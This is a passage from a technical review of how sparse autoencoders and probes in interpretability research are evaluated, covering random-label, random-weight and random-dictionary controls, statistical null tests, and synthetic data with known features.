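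Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity, and detection is poorly suited to finding it. If a latent for mathematics doesn't fire where a more specific algebra latent does, the test's active texts will exclude those cases. The inactive texts are chosen at random, so few of them will be about algebra. The label "mathematics" can therefore get a nearly perfect score even though the latent systematically misses algebra.

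Zhang and Wang describe a related failure that they call sharding, in which two latents contribute nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "my" and "whose". Adding either latent's direction to the model's activations made the same next word more likely in most of the prompts they tried. Among pairs of latents with similar directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly where the other also fired, which is compatible with absorption. Each latent in such a pair can look clear on its own, so Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, have experts compare similar latents in pairs before assessing any descriptions.

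### Comparisons with human judgement

Paulo and colleagues compared automated label scores with human ratings, and the best rank correlation they found was 0.69. At that level, one ranking accounts for less than half of the variation in the other. The scores can help compare large groups of descriptions, but they are a weak basis for judging any single latent.

Noise in an automated test can also make a latent look less interpretable than it is. Tian and colleagues examined latents with high sensitivity but low label scores. Most looked interpretable, and they attributed the low scores to noise in the automated test. This inspection was informal and lacked the blinding they used for the generated texts.

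Kim and colleagues point out that a single score can't show whether a latent fires on texts with nothing in common or the language model overlooked a pattern that is there. Their system lets experts separate these two failures for the 16,384 latents of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B. It displays three independently written descriptions of each latent next to texts from its whole range of activation strengths. Experts look for a pattern in the texts before they read the descriptions, then record whether the descriptions missed a feature of the wording, missed the context, or had no coherent pattern to find. They label a small number of latents by hand, and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest. When the descriptions missed the wording or the context, the latent may still be understandable, and a better description would raise its score without any change to the SAE.

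## Controls with random labels, random weights and random dictionaries

Human ratings can show whether a description fits a latent, but not whether the latent reflects anything the network learned, because a person could describe a latent from an untrained network just as accurately. Researchers check for this with a null test, in which they remove what a score is supposed to detect, recompute the score and compare the results. If the score stays high, a high score is not evidence that the thing is there. Suppose 90% of SAEs on trained networks score above 0.8, and so do 85% of SAEs on untrained ones. A score above 0.8 then raises the odds that the network is trained by a factor of only 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06.

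A null test checks only the effect of what the researcher removed. Random labels break the link between a label and the language but leave the network intact. Random weights erase what the network learned but leave the text unchanged. A random dictionary limits what the SAE can learn, but the activations still come from a trained network. If a score fails one of these tests, the measure itself is flawed. The tests are much less useful for detecting whether researchers scored only the parts that were easy to read.

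### Random labels

A probe that predicts parts of speech from a network's activations may have found something the network represents, or it may have learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how easily a probe can learn a task from its training examples. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using English sentences that linguists had tagged with 45 parts of speech.

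The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags, drawn at random to match the frequencies of the real tags. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so if "dog" is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, it has that tag wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag, and it can only guess on words missing from its training data.

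The table gives results in per cent for probes on ELMo's first layer. Probe selectivity is the first accuracy minus the second.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

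The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger multilayer probe beats the ordinary linear one by more than 20 points on the control task. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe can learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word. Dropout was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't help. At a typical setting, selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

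The control task measures what a probe could memorise, but the probe may not have relied on memorising in the real task, so a selectivity of 4.5 does not mean that only 4.5 points of the accuracy come from the network. Hewitt and Liang did find a hint that the multilayer probe constructs distinctions of its own. It often tagged the "Systems" in a company name such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They suspect that the multilayer probe picked up "ends in s" and "is a proper noun" separately and combined them.

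A probe with low selectivity may still have found something. On a harder task, predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on, a multilayer probe scored 92.3% and a simpler one 89.0%, but the multilayer probe scored 0.7 points higher on the control task than on the real one, giving it a selectivity of −0.7. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the multilayer ones were still more accurate than the simple one, or nearly as accurate. They conclude that ELMo encodes some information about sentence structure in a form that the simple probe cannot extract.

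They also compared ELMo with a random representation, which passed ELMo's trained word embeddings through layers with untrained weights. A linear probe had an accuracy of 96.3% on this representation and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy barely distinguished trained layers from untrained ones. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the random layers and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to individual words being easier to identify in the random layers, which lets a probe rely on word identity. In ELMo's second layer, the probe has to rely more on what the network has computed from context.

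### What control accuracy depends on

If accuracy on a control task with random labels depends only on the probe, it should be the same whichever network the activations come from. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this with GPT-2 small in *Probing via Prompting*. On a part-of-speech control task, a multilayer probe scored 69.6% with GPT-2's trained weights and 45.7% after they reset the weights at random. A linear probe fell from 48.8% to 35.8%. The probes had the same capacity in both runs, so the drop must come from the activations. Selectivity therefore mixes the probe's capacity to memorise with how easily it can recognise words in the activations.

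The choice of control can change which method looks best. Li and colleagues proposed an alternative to probes in which they train a short prefix that prompts GPT-2 itself to give the answer. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of their three methods, at 19.8, against 24.4 for the multilayer probe and 40.8 for the linear one. They then ran the real task on GPT-2 with random weights, where a good method should find very little. Prompting did best on this control, scoring 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag, while the multilayer probe scored 47.9% and the linear one 38.8%.

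Hewitt and Liang's results show the same dependence. The linear probe's control accuracy was 75.7% on the random layers and 65.2% on ELMo's second layer, and they rely on that difference to explain the result. Selectivity is easiest to interpret when researchers compare probes on the same activations. When they compare different layers or networks, a change in selectivity may only mean that words are harder to identify.

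### Information that is present but hard to use

A more basic objection comes from information theory. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the data-processing inequality. If T is the property of interest, R the activation and c any function applied to it, then

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

where I(T; R) is the mutual information, a measure of how much R reduces uncertainty about T. Processing can lose information but never add any. The same holds for the network, which computes R from the sentence, so no layer can contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If the network loses nothing on the way, every layer contains exactly as much as the sentence, and a strong enough probe can recover anything that is computable from the input.

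A reversible cipher preserves all the information in a sentence, so a large enough probe could in principle learn to tag parts of speech in the encrypted text. Its success would not be evidence that the cipher represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data could learn such a task from any lossless encoding.

Pimentel and colleagues propose a different kind of control. They keep the labels and replace the activation with a function of it, such as a fixed vector for each word that ignores the rest of the sentence. The gain

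G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

then measures how much context adds. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, so in practice researchers train one probe on R and another on c(R) and take the difference between their prediction errors. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) sets out the error in this estimate, which is the gap between how far each probe falls short of the best possible predictions. The estimate is good if both probes fall short by about the same amount. The quality of the probe therefore still matters, even though the theory was meant to take it out of the question.

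*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) lists the data-processing inequality among several properties of information theory that clash with intuitions about machine learning. Intuitively, a network achieves something when it turns raw text into a representation from which a linear probe can read grammar, but this processing can't increase the mutual information with grammar. The intuition seems more useful for judging how understandable a network is, because people need to find a property in a form they can use. A property that only a very large probe can extract is present but not legible, which is a reason to prefer simple probes.

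### Random weights

Label scores raise a similar problem, because a latent may be easy to describe only because text contains regularities. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

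- the ordinary trained network;
- a network with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the network as it was before its first training step;
- the trained network with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different each time it occurred.

For every SAE, they sampled 100 latents at random, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection. They expected chance-level scores for the version with noise, since its latents could not respond consistently to any word.

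The label scores for the trained network and the three randomised ones were much closer to each other than to those for the noise version. Explained variance showed broadly the same pattern. The results held across model sizes and several SAE settings, and when the researchers trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much data. In one test on Pythia-1B, an SAE with a dictionary only twice as wide as the activation, and four latents active at a time, was clearly worse at reconstruction than the standard SAEs but had similar label scores. Loss recovered is not useful in this comparison, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

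A random network can produce describable latents because it responds to each word consistently. One latent from layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network responded most strongly to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. "The word 'trainers'" is a clear and accurate label for those examples, but they don't show that the network distinguishes the meanings. The language model's description was less accurate and also mentioned units of measurement and abbreviations.

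A plausible reason is that multiplying by random weights preserves the features already in the input. If an activation is a sum of a few features plus noise, x = Dz + noise, then a random weight matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z plus transformed noise. The features keep the same strengths but lie along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that small random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were. They did not settle how much of the result comes from structure in the text and how much from the random network.

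One measure did separate trained from random networks. For each latent, the researchers took the examples on which it fired most strongly and calculated how its total activation was distributed over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is token t's share of the activation. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that divides its activation evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents came to represent ideas that many words can express. In the randomised networks it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way.

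The noise version had high entropy in every layer, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. The trained network differed in having a group of latents with both high entropy and good label scores, which fired on many different words and still fitted their descriptions. In the randomised networks, label scores tended to fall as entropy rose. This difference is lost when label scores are averaged, because a latent for one word counts as much as a latent for an abstract idea.

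Heap and colleagues have softened their conclusions. In the first version of their paper, they said that random and trained transformers produce similarly interpretable latents, and that SAEs may therefore offer limited insight into what a network computes. In the January 2026 version, they say that the scores can be surprisingly similar under certain conditions. They add that SAEs on trained networks may well find meaningful features, that those features are more complex and abstract, and that the evaluation is at fault. They also cite Bricken and colleagues, who got a contrary result for a one-layer model. The later claim fits the entropy results better. An average label score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned, but some individual latents may still reflect learning.

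### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network trained and restricted the SAE. Most of their experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and never changes, but the encoder can learn.
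- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder can learn here too.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random and fixed. Training sets only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Each baseline figure is from the best baseline on that metric, which is not always the same one. The table averages three training runs of one SAE design, BatchTopK, with about 160 latents active per token. It omits label scores because the researchers computed them for only one run.

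| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The label score of 0.87 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, the mildest of the three. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with some other direction that training has found. That is nearly 30 times what chance would typically give, since two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions usually have a cosine of about 0.02.

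Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the probability of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match with an arbitrary feature, but a partial match is still possible. They also found that a tenth of the way through normal training, a standard SAE's directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting directions, while its explained variance had reached 0.82. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore more like an ordinary SAE stopped early in training than a random dictionary.

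The free encoder matters even more for label scores, which didn't change when Chanin shuffled the decoder. The frozen encoder is the more relevant null for these scores, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. That is still a substantial share of apparently describable latents for an encoder with random weights.

The researchers scored 200 randomly chosen live latents per SAE, so hand-picking does not explain the averages. But they took their examples, such as latents for kindness and future deadlines, from the best performers among the 200, which makes the baselines look more impressive than a random selection would.

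On sparse probing, the fully trained SAE scores 0.72 and the frozen encoder 0.64. That gap is large for this metric, because Karvonen and colleagues reported 0.65 for raw entries of the activation at the same layer, without any SAE. The fully trained SAE improves on that figure by only about 0.07, and the frozen encoder doesn't improve on it. The numbers come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the frozen encoder loses most of what an SAE adds on this test. With five latents per probe, the fully trained SAE leads by 0.05 to 0.13.

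The causal editing score also needs care, because it averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 for causal editing. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527. All the dictionaries scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on that model and on layer 19 of Gemma, so the metric barely distinguished them. On layer 12 of Gemma, where the results are more informative, the soft-frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE, while the other two baselines fell short.

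Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, so "match" is too strong a word for the overall results. With only three runs on each side, the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences. The experiments do show that a dictionary severely restricted in what it can learn can get scores that researchers would ordinarily consider respectable. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general, and advise researchers to train the three baselines alongside any new design and compare the gaps on each metric. They also report that SAEs can reconstruct artificial data well while missing most of its true features.

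### Could the baselines succeed by chance?

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary alone can inflate probing scores, because among tens of thousands of latents some will correlate with a concept by chance. A short calculation shows how much chance can do. If m latents are pure noise, independent of each other and of the labels, the largest correlation with a label over N examples is roughly

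√(2 ln m ÷ N)

With 73,728 latents and 1,000 examples, the largest correlation expected by chance between a latent and the label is about 0.15. If the two classes are equally common, the best cut-off on that latent would classify about 56% of those examples correctly. It would classify only half of new examples correctly, because the correlation arose by chance in the original sample. SAEBench chooses latents on one set of texts and measures accuracy on another, so chance alone should give an accuracy of 0.50, which is below the frozen encoder's 0.64.

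The random latents must therefore carry real information about the concepts, which can come from the activations. A random direction is never exactly perpendicular to a concept's direction, and the best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions will have a cosine of roughly 0.1 with any given concept. Suppose, for illustration, that texts with and without the concept are seven standard deviations apart along the concept's direction, so that an ideal probe would make almost no mistakes. If the other variation is equally large in all directions, the texts will be about 0.7 standard deviations apart along the best random direction. A simple cut-off then gives about 64% accuracy on both old and new texts.

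This is only a sketch, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. But it shows why dictionary size is a minor part of the explanation, since going from 2,304 random directions to 73,728 improves the best cosine by only about a fifth. Most of the accuracy depends on how strongly the network's activations separate the concept. The frozen-encoder result is therefore a reason to doubt that a good probing score reflects what the SAE learned. It doesn't cast doubt on whether the network represents the concept, because the random latents would have failed if the activations lacked that structure.

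Random directions can also contain information about the network. For the frozen decoder in the table, the researchers drew directions that followed the overall pattern of variation in real activations. When they drew directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430 and the one-latent probing score fell from 0.692 to 0.669.

### Metrics that pass

Some metrics that reward prediction do respond to these controls. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, studied SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used photographs of birds for which people had recorded attributes such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each attribute they looked for the latent, or the group of up to three latents, that fired on the images with the attribute and stayed silent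 on the rest. They measured the match with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of firings that occur on images with the attribute, and recall is the share of images with the attribute on which the latents fire. The matching score is the average F1 over all attributes.

The matching score was clearly lower for an SAE with untrained weights and for random activations than for trained SAEs. Of the existing metrics computed for the same conditions, one that measures how similar the images activating a latent are changed little. Another, based on how well a trained predictor can link latents to attributes, separated the conditions on the everyday scenes but not on the bird photographs. A third, which measures whether images that are neighbours in the original activations remain neighbours in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for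 the trained ones.

In the most sensitive test, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph, for instance turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street scene. They then checked whether the matched latents switched on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared. For the untrained SAE and the random activations, the score on this test fell to nearly zero.

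The matching score rewards prediction as much as sparse probing does, so rewarding prediction is not enough to make a metric fail. The difference may arise because the matching score is stricter. A trained classifier in sparse probing can exploit a modest difference in average activation, whereas a high F1 score requires the latents to fire when the attribute is present and rarely otherwise. Klotz and colleagues also used an untrained SAE as their control, while every baseline of Korznikov and colleagues could still learn something, so nobody yet knows whether the matching score would pass Korznikov and colleagues' harder test. The dictionaries were also small, with at most 4,096 latents.

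Even in this study, the untrained SAE's matching score rose with dictionary size, because more latents give more chances for a spurious match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score before comparing SAEs of different sizes. But for one SAE design on the bird photographs, the corrected matching score still rose up to 2,048 latents, while the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. A latent that responds to something that often occurs with an attribute, such as a background, can predict the attribute across a collection of photographs but fail to respond when only the attribute changes.

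### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such controls routine. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions, because it tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

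The paper reproduces the effect in a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. Many combinations of layer and direction passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the isolated correlations, but it wouldn't help with harder cases, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

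Under the proposal, researchers should treat an interpretability result as an estimate and report it with its uncertainty and a comparison with suitable nulls. They should specify which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they would accept and how they measure error. For a probe, the question is which label goes with an activation, the acceptable explanations might be all linear classifiers, and the error is the share of wrong answers. By this standard, researchers who cite a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes a concept are claiming something they didn't measure.

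Testing against random weights can be cheap. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, then calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) ÷ (B + 1)

If the trained network outscores all 20 copies, p is 1 ÷ 21, or just under 0.05. For probing, the paper reports that this kind of test eliminates some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects considerably smaller. Researchers also need to report the size of the gap, because a trained network could beat all 20 copies by a trivial margin.

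The control should match the claim being tested. Partly trained versions of a network can show whether a feature depends on late training. Randomizing the weights in a single block can show whether that block matters. Randomly rotating the activations scrambles the individual neurons but preserves everything a linear probe can read, so it is a suitable control for claims about neurons but useless for testing the probe.

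An explanation can beat a null without being the right one, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements equally well, and all of them may do better on the trained network than on a random one. The paper describes this ambiguity as the deeper problem and recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit or ask further questions to distinguish them. It also excludes studies of what people understand, because its framework measures how faithful an explanation is to the network. A faithful explanation could beat every null and still be too complicated for anyone to follow.

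## Artificial data whose true features are known

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features, so when several explanations fit the network equally well, researchers can't check which is right. They can instead choose a set of features, generate artificial activations from it, train an SAE on those activations and count how many of the chosen features the SAE finds. This measures coverage directly, which no score computed on a real model does.

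### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues ran this test alongside their experiments with frozen dictionaries. They drew 3,200 random unit vectors f_i in 100 dimensions and built each activation as

x = Σ b_i c_i f_i

where b_i is 1 if feature i is active and 0 if it isn't, and c_i is a random positive strength. Features switched on independently of each other, about 20 at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, one for each true feature, and a target of 20 active latents, so their settings matched the data exactly.

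For each true feature, the researchers found the latent with the most similar direction:

recovery(f_i) = the largest cosine similarity between f_i and any latent's direction

In a dictionary of 3,200 random directions, the best match for a given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.35. A cosine above 0.8 is therefore good evidence that the SAE has found the feature.

In one version of the data, all features fired equally often. Three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

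The other version was closer to real activations, where some features are common and most are rare. Its features fired on anywhere from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also regard that success as an artefact of the simple data, because frozen versions of TopK scored about as well as the trained one on Gemma-2-2B. That inference is weak because their Gemma tests used the same metrics they criticise for failing to show whether an SAE has found true features. TopK might therefore recover more features on real models without scoring any higher.

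### How a few features can carry most of the variance

A small example shows how explained variance can be high when recovery is low. Suppose 100 features have directions at right angles to each other and a strength of 1 whenever they fire. Ten of them fire on 10% of inputs and the other 90 on 0.1%. A feature that fires with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance:

- The ten common features contribute 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.90.
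- The 90 rare features contribute 90 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.09.

An SAE that found only the ten common features would explain 91% of the variance (0.90 ÷ 0.99) but miss 90% of the features.

In the long-tailed data, Korznikov and colleagues spread the firing rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings and roughly the same share of the variance. The most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%, so removing the other 57% from the data would have almost no effect on explained variance.

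Frequent features don't account for the whole score, though. If the three weaker designs had reproduced only the features they recovered, their explained variance would have been about 0.55, not 0.71. They must have reconstructed the rest with latents that match no true feature. On the equal-rate data, the same designs matched hardly any true features but still explained two-thirds of the variance. A researcher who interpreted the unmatched latents would be describing directions that played no part in generating the data.

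### Many dictionaries for the same activations

Latents that match nothing can still reconstruct well because different dictionaries can produce the same activations. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Suppose the direction (1, 0) means "animal" and (0, 1) means "dog", and that the dog feature never fires without the animal feature. A text about a dog might have the activation (3, 1). The true dictionary rebuilds it as

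(3, 1) = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

A dictionary that replaces the dog direction with (1, 1) rebuilds it just as well:

(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1)

Only an activation such as (0, 1), a dog without an animal, would distinguish the two dictionaries, and the data never contains one. Rebuilding it from the second dictionary takes a negative strength, which an ordinary SAE doesn't allow. The standard training objective even favors the second dictionary, which is wrong, because its sparsity penalty is smaller. With directions scaled to length 1, its latent strengths add up to about 3.4, compared with 4 in the true dictionary. The pressure to reduce this penalty also causes absorption.

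*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which this ambiguity disappears. Under them, any method that reconstructs the data with a limited number of active entries must recover the original dictionary, apart from trivial changes such as the order of its entries. One common condition concerns the "spark" of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if each activation combines at most m features and the spark is greater than 2m, only one combination of m or fewer features can produce a given activation. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a spark of 101, while 2m is about 40 in the data of Korznikov and colleagues. The right answer was therefore unique for an SAE that reconstructed the activations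 perfectly. However, three of the designs left about a third of the variance unexplained, and many wrong dictionaries can reconstruct the data with that much error.

Even a known dictionary may not determine which latents activate. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well but activate different latents on the same input. It also proves that two separately trained SAEs will nearly agree if their reconstruction error is low, latents that fire on the same or similar inputs have sufficiently distinct directions, and the data contains varied enough combinations of features, which requires that no two features always occur together.

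Nelson and colleagues modified the standard TopK design to meet these conditions. Their version allows negative strengths, penalises overlapping directions and gives the encoder several steps to choose its latents. On artificial data with 4,096 features, pairs of modified SAEs trained from different random seeds learned almost identical dictionaries, with an average cosine of 0.999 between matched directions. The average for ordinary TopK SAEs was 0.61, partly because they could not represent the negative strengths in the data.

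The improvement did not carry over to real activations. On Pythia-160M, the modified design had the lowest reconstruction error of the four that Nelson and colleagues tested, but its SAEs were slightly less consistent with one another than ordinary TopK SAEs. The cosine between matched directions was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for TopK, and the overlap between the sets of latents that fired on the same input was 0.38, compared with 0.40.

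### Do SAEs on real models agree?

Two SAEs that find different features in the same network can't both have found the complete and correct list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. They suggest treating an SAE's features as one useful way to break up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

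Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network's activations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of features, and that every small group of features can occur together in enough different strengths. They prove that, under these assumptions, the true dictionary is the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many active entries for some inputs.

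They also prove that an SAE too small to hold every feature should find the most frequent ones first. If p_i is the firing rate of feature i, and T(m) is the combined firing rate of all features beyond the m most frequent, an SAE with m latents will recover feature i when

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

for some constant C. This guarantee requires suitable sparsity and a reconstruction error close to the best possible. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, there were as many latents as features, so the best possible error was zero. Their SAEs did not come close to that, and the guarantee did not apply to them, although they too favoured frequent features.

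To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Two directions matched if their cosine was at least 0.7, which is an angle of up to about 45 degrees. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. The figure for principal component analysis was at most 15% and usually close to zero. More frequent features were more likely to persist.

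These results are compatible with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, which would make up 2% of a dictionary with 131,000 latents. The frequent features can stay the same from one training run to the next while a long tail of rarer ones changes. Agreement between SAEs also doesn't prove that the shared features are real, because two SAEs can learn the same wrong features. In the animal and dog example, the standard objective would push every SAE trained with it towards the same wrong direction.

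Peng and colleagues also predict that broad features lost to absorption should return in large enough SAEs. They tested this on spelling prefixes, places and species, and SAEs of the two largest sizes were best at detecting both broad and narrow categories. For words starting with "a", detection of the broad category worsened and then improved as the dictionary grew. The dip disappeared when they allowed smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so overly strict sparsity may have caused it. These results are more hopeful than those from SAEBench, where absorption worsened as dictionaries grew, but the two studies used different models and sparsity settings.

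### Correlated and hierarchical features

In real text, features seldom fire independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations that include some of this structure. Chanin later used them to audit SAEBench's metrics. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A child feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal". Other correlations link features more loosely, and a few features fire far more often than the rest.

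The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents because they expect SAEs for real language models to have fewer latents than there are true features. They matched each latent to a planted feature and used the F1 score to measure how well it detected that feature. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88, while simple probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information needed to detect these features, but the SAEs failed to extract some of it.

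The F1 score is an average over latents, so it measures how good the latents are but not how much of the data they cover. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, even an SAE with a perfect F1 score would leave at least 12,288 features without a latent of their own.

Reconstruction was again a poor guide to the quality of the latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite reconstructing poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but had poor latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also put the same features into fewer dimensions, which made the features' directions overlap more. The Matching Pursuit SAEs then explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, because they were using accidental overlaps to reconstruct the data.

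Stronger correlations between features also raised explained variance for most designs and slightly lowered F1 scores. An SAE can use fewer latents by merging features that often fire together, which improves reconstruction but makes those features harder to tell apart. The effect of correlation was small compared with that of overlapping directions. The designs ranked in roughly the same order when the hierarchy was deeper.

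Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this data. The table shows the results with a target of 20 active latents. Recovery is the average cosine between true and learned directions.

| Design | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Here the designs that reconstructed better also recovered more, and Matryoshka came last instead of first. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the reversal is a reason not to conclude from either ranking which designs are better. Both teams found that SAEs can explain most of the variance while falling well short of recovering the true features.

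### How far artificial data can be trusted

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Its features are straight directions by construction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that adding correlations between their independent features would only make the task harder.

Both arguments assume the artificial data is at least as easy as real activations, which isn't certain. Korznikov and colleagues had about 20 features active in 100 dimensions, whereas SynthSAEBench has 34 in 768. A typical feature's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbor is about 0.36 in their data and 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. The SynthSAEBench figure is an estimate of how crowded a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would be if it held a billion features, and nobody knows how many it holds. If real networks store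 fewer features, or arrange them to interfere less, SAEs could do better on them than on either artificial dataset. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that full recovery is possible in the extreme case where almost every input has only one active feature, if the dictionary is large enough and the directions don't interfere positively.

Real networks may also be harder in ways nobody has modelled. Some concepts may not correspond to single directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that there may be other structures they haven't thought of. The recovery percentages are therefore not estimates for any real language model, but they do show that explained variance can be 0.7 or even 0.9 when most of the features are missed.

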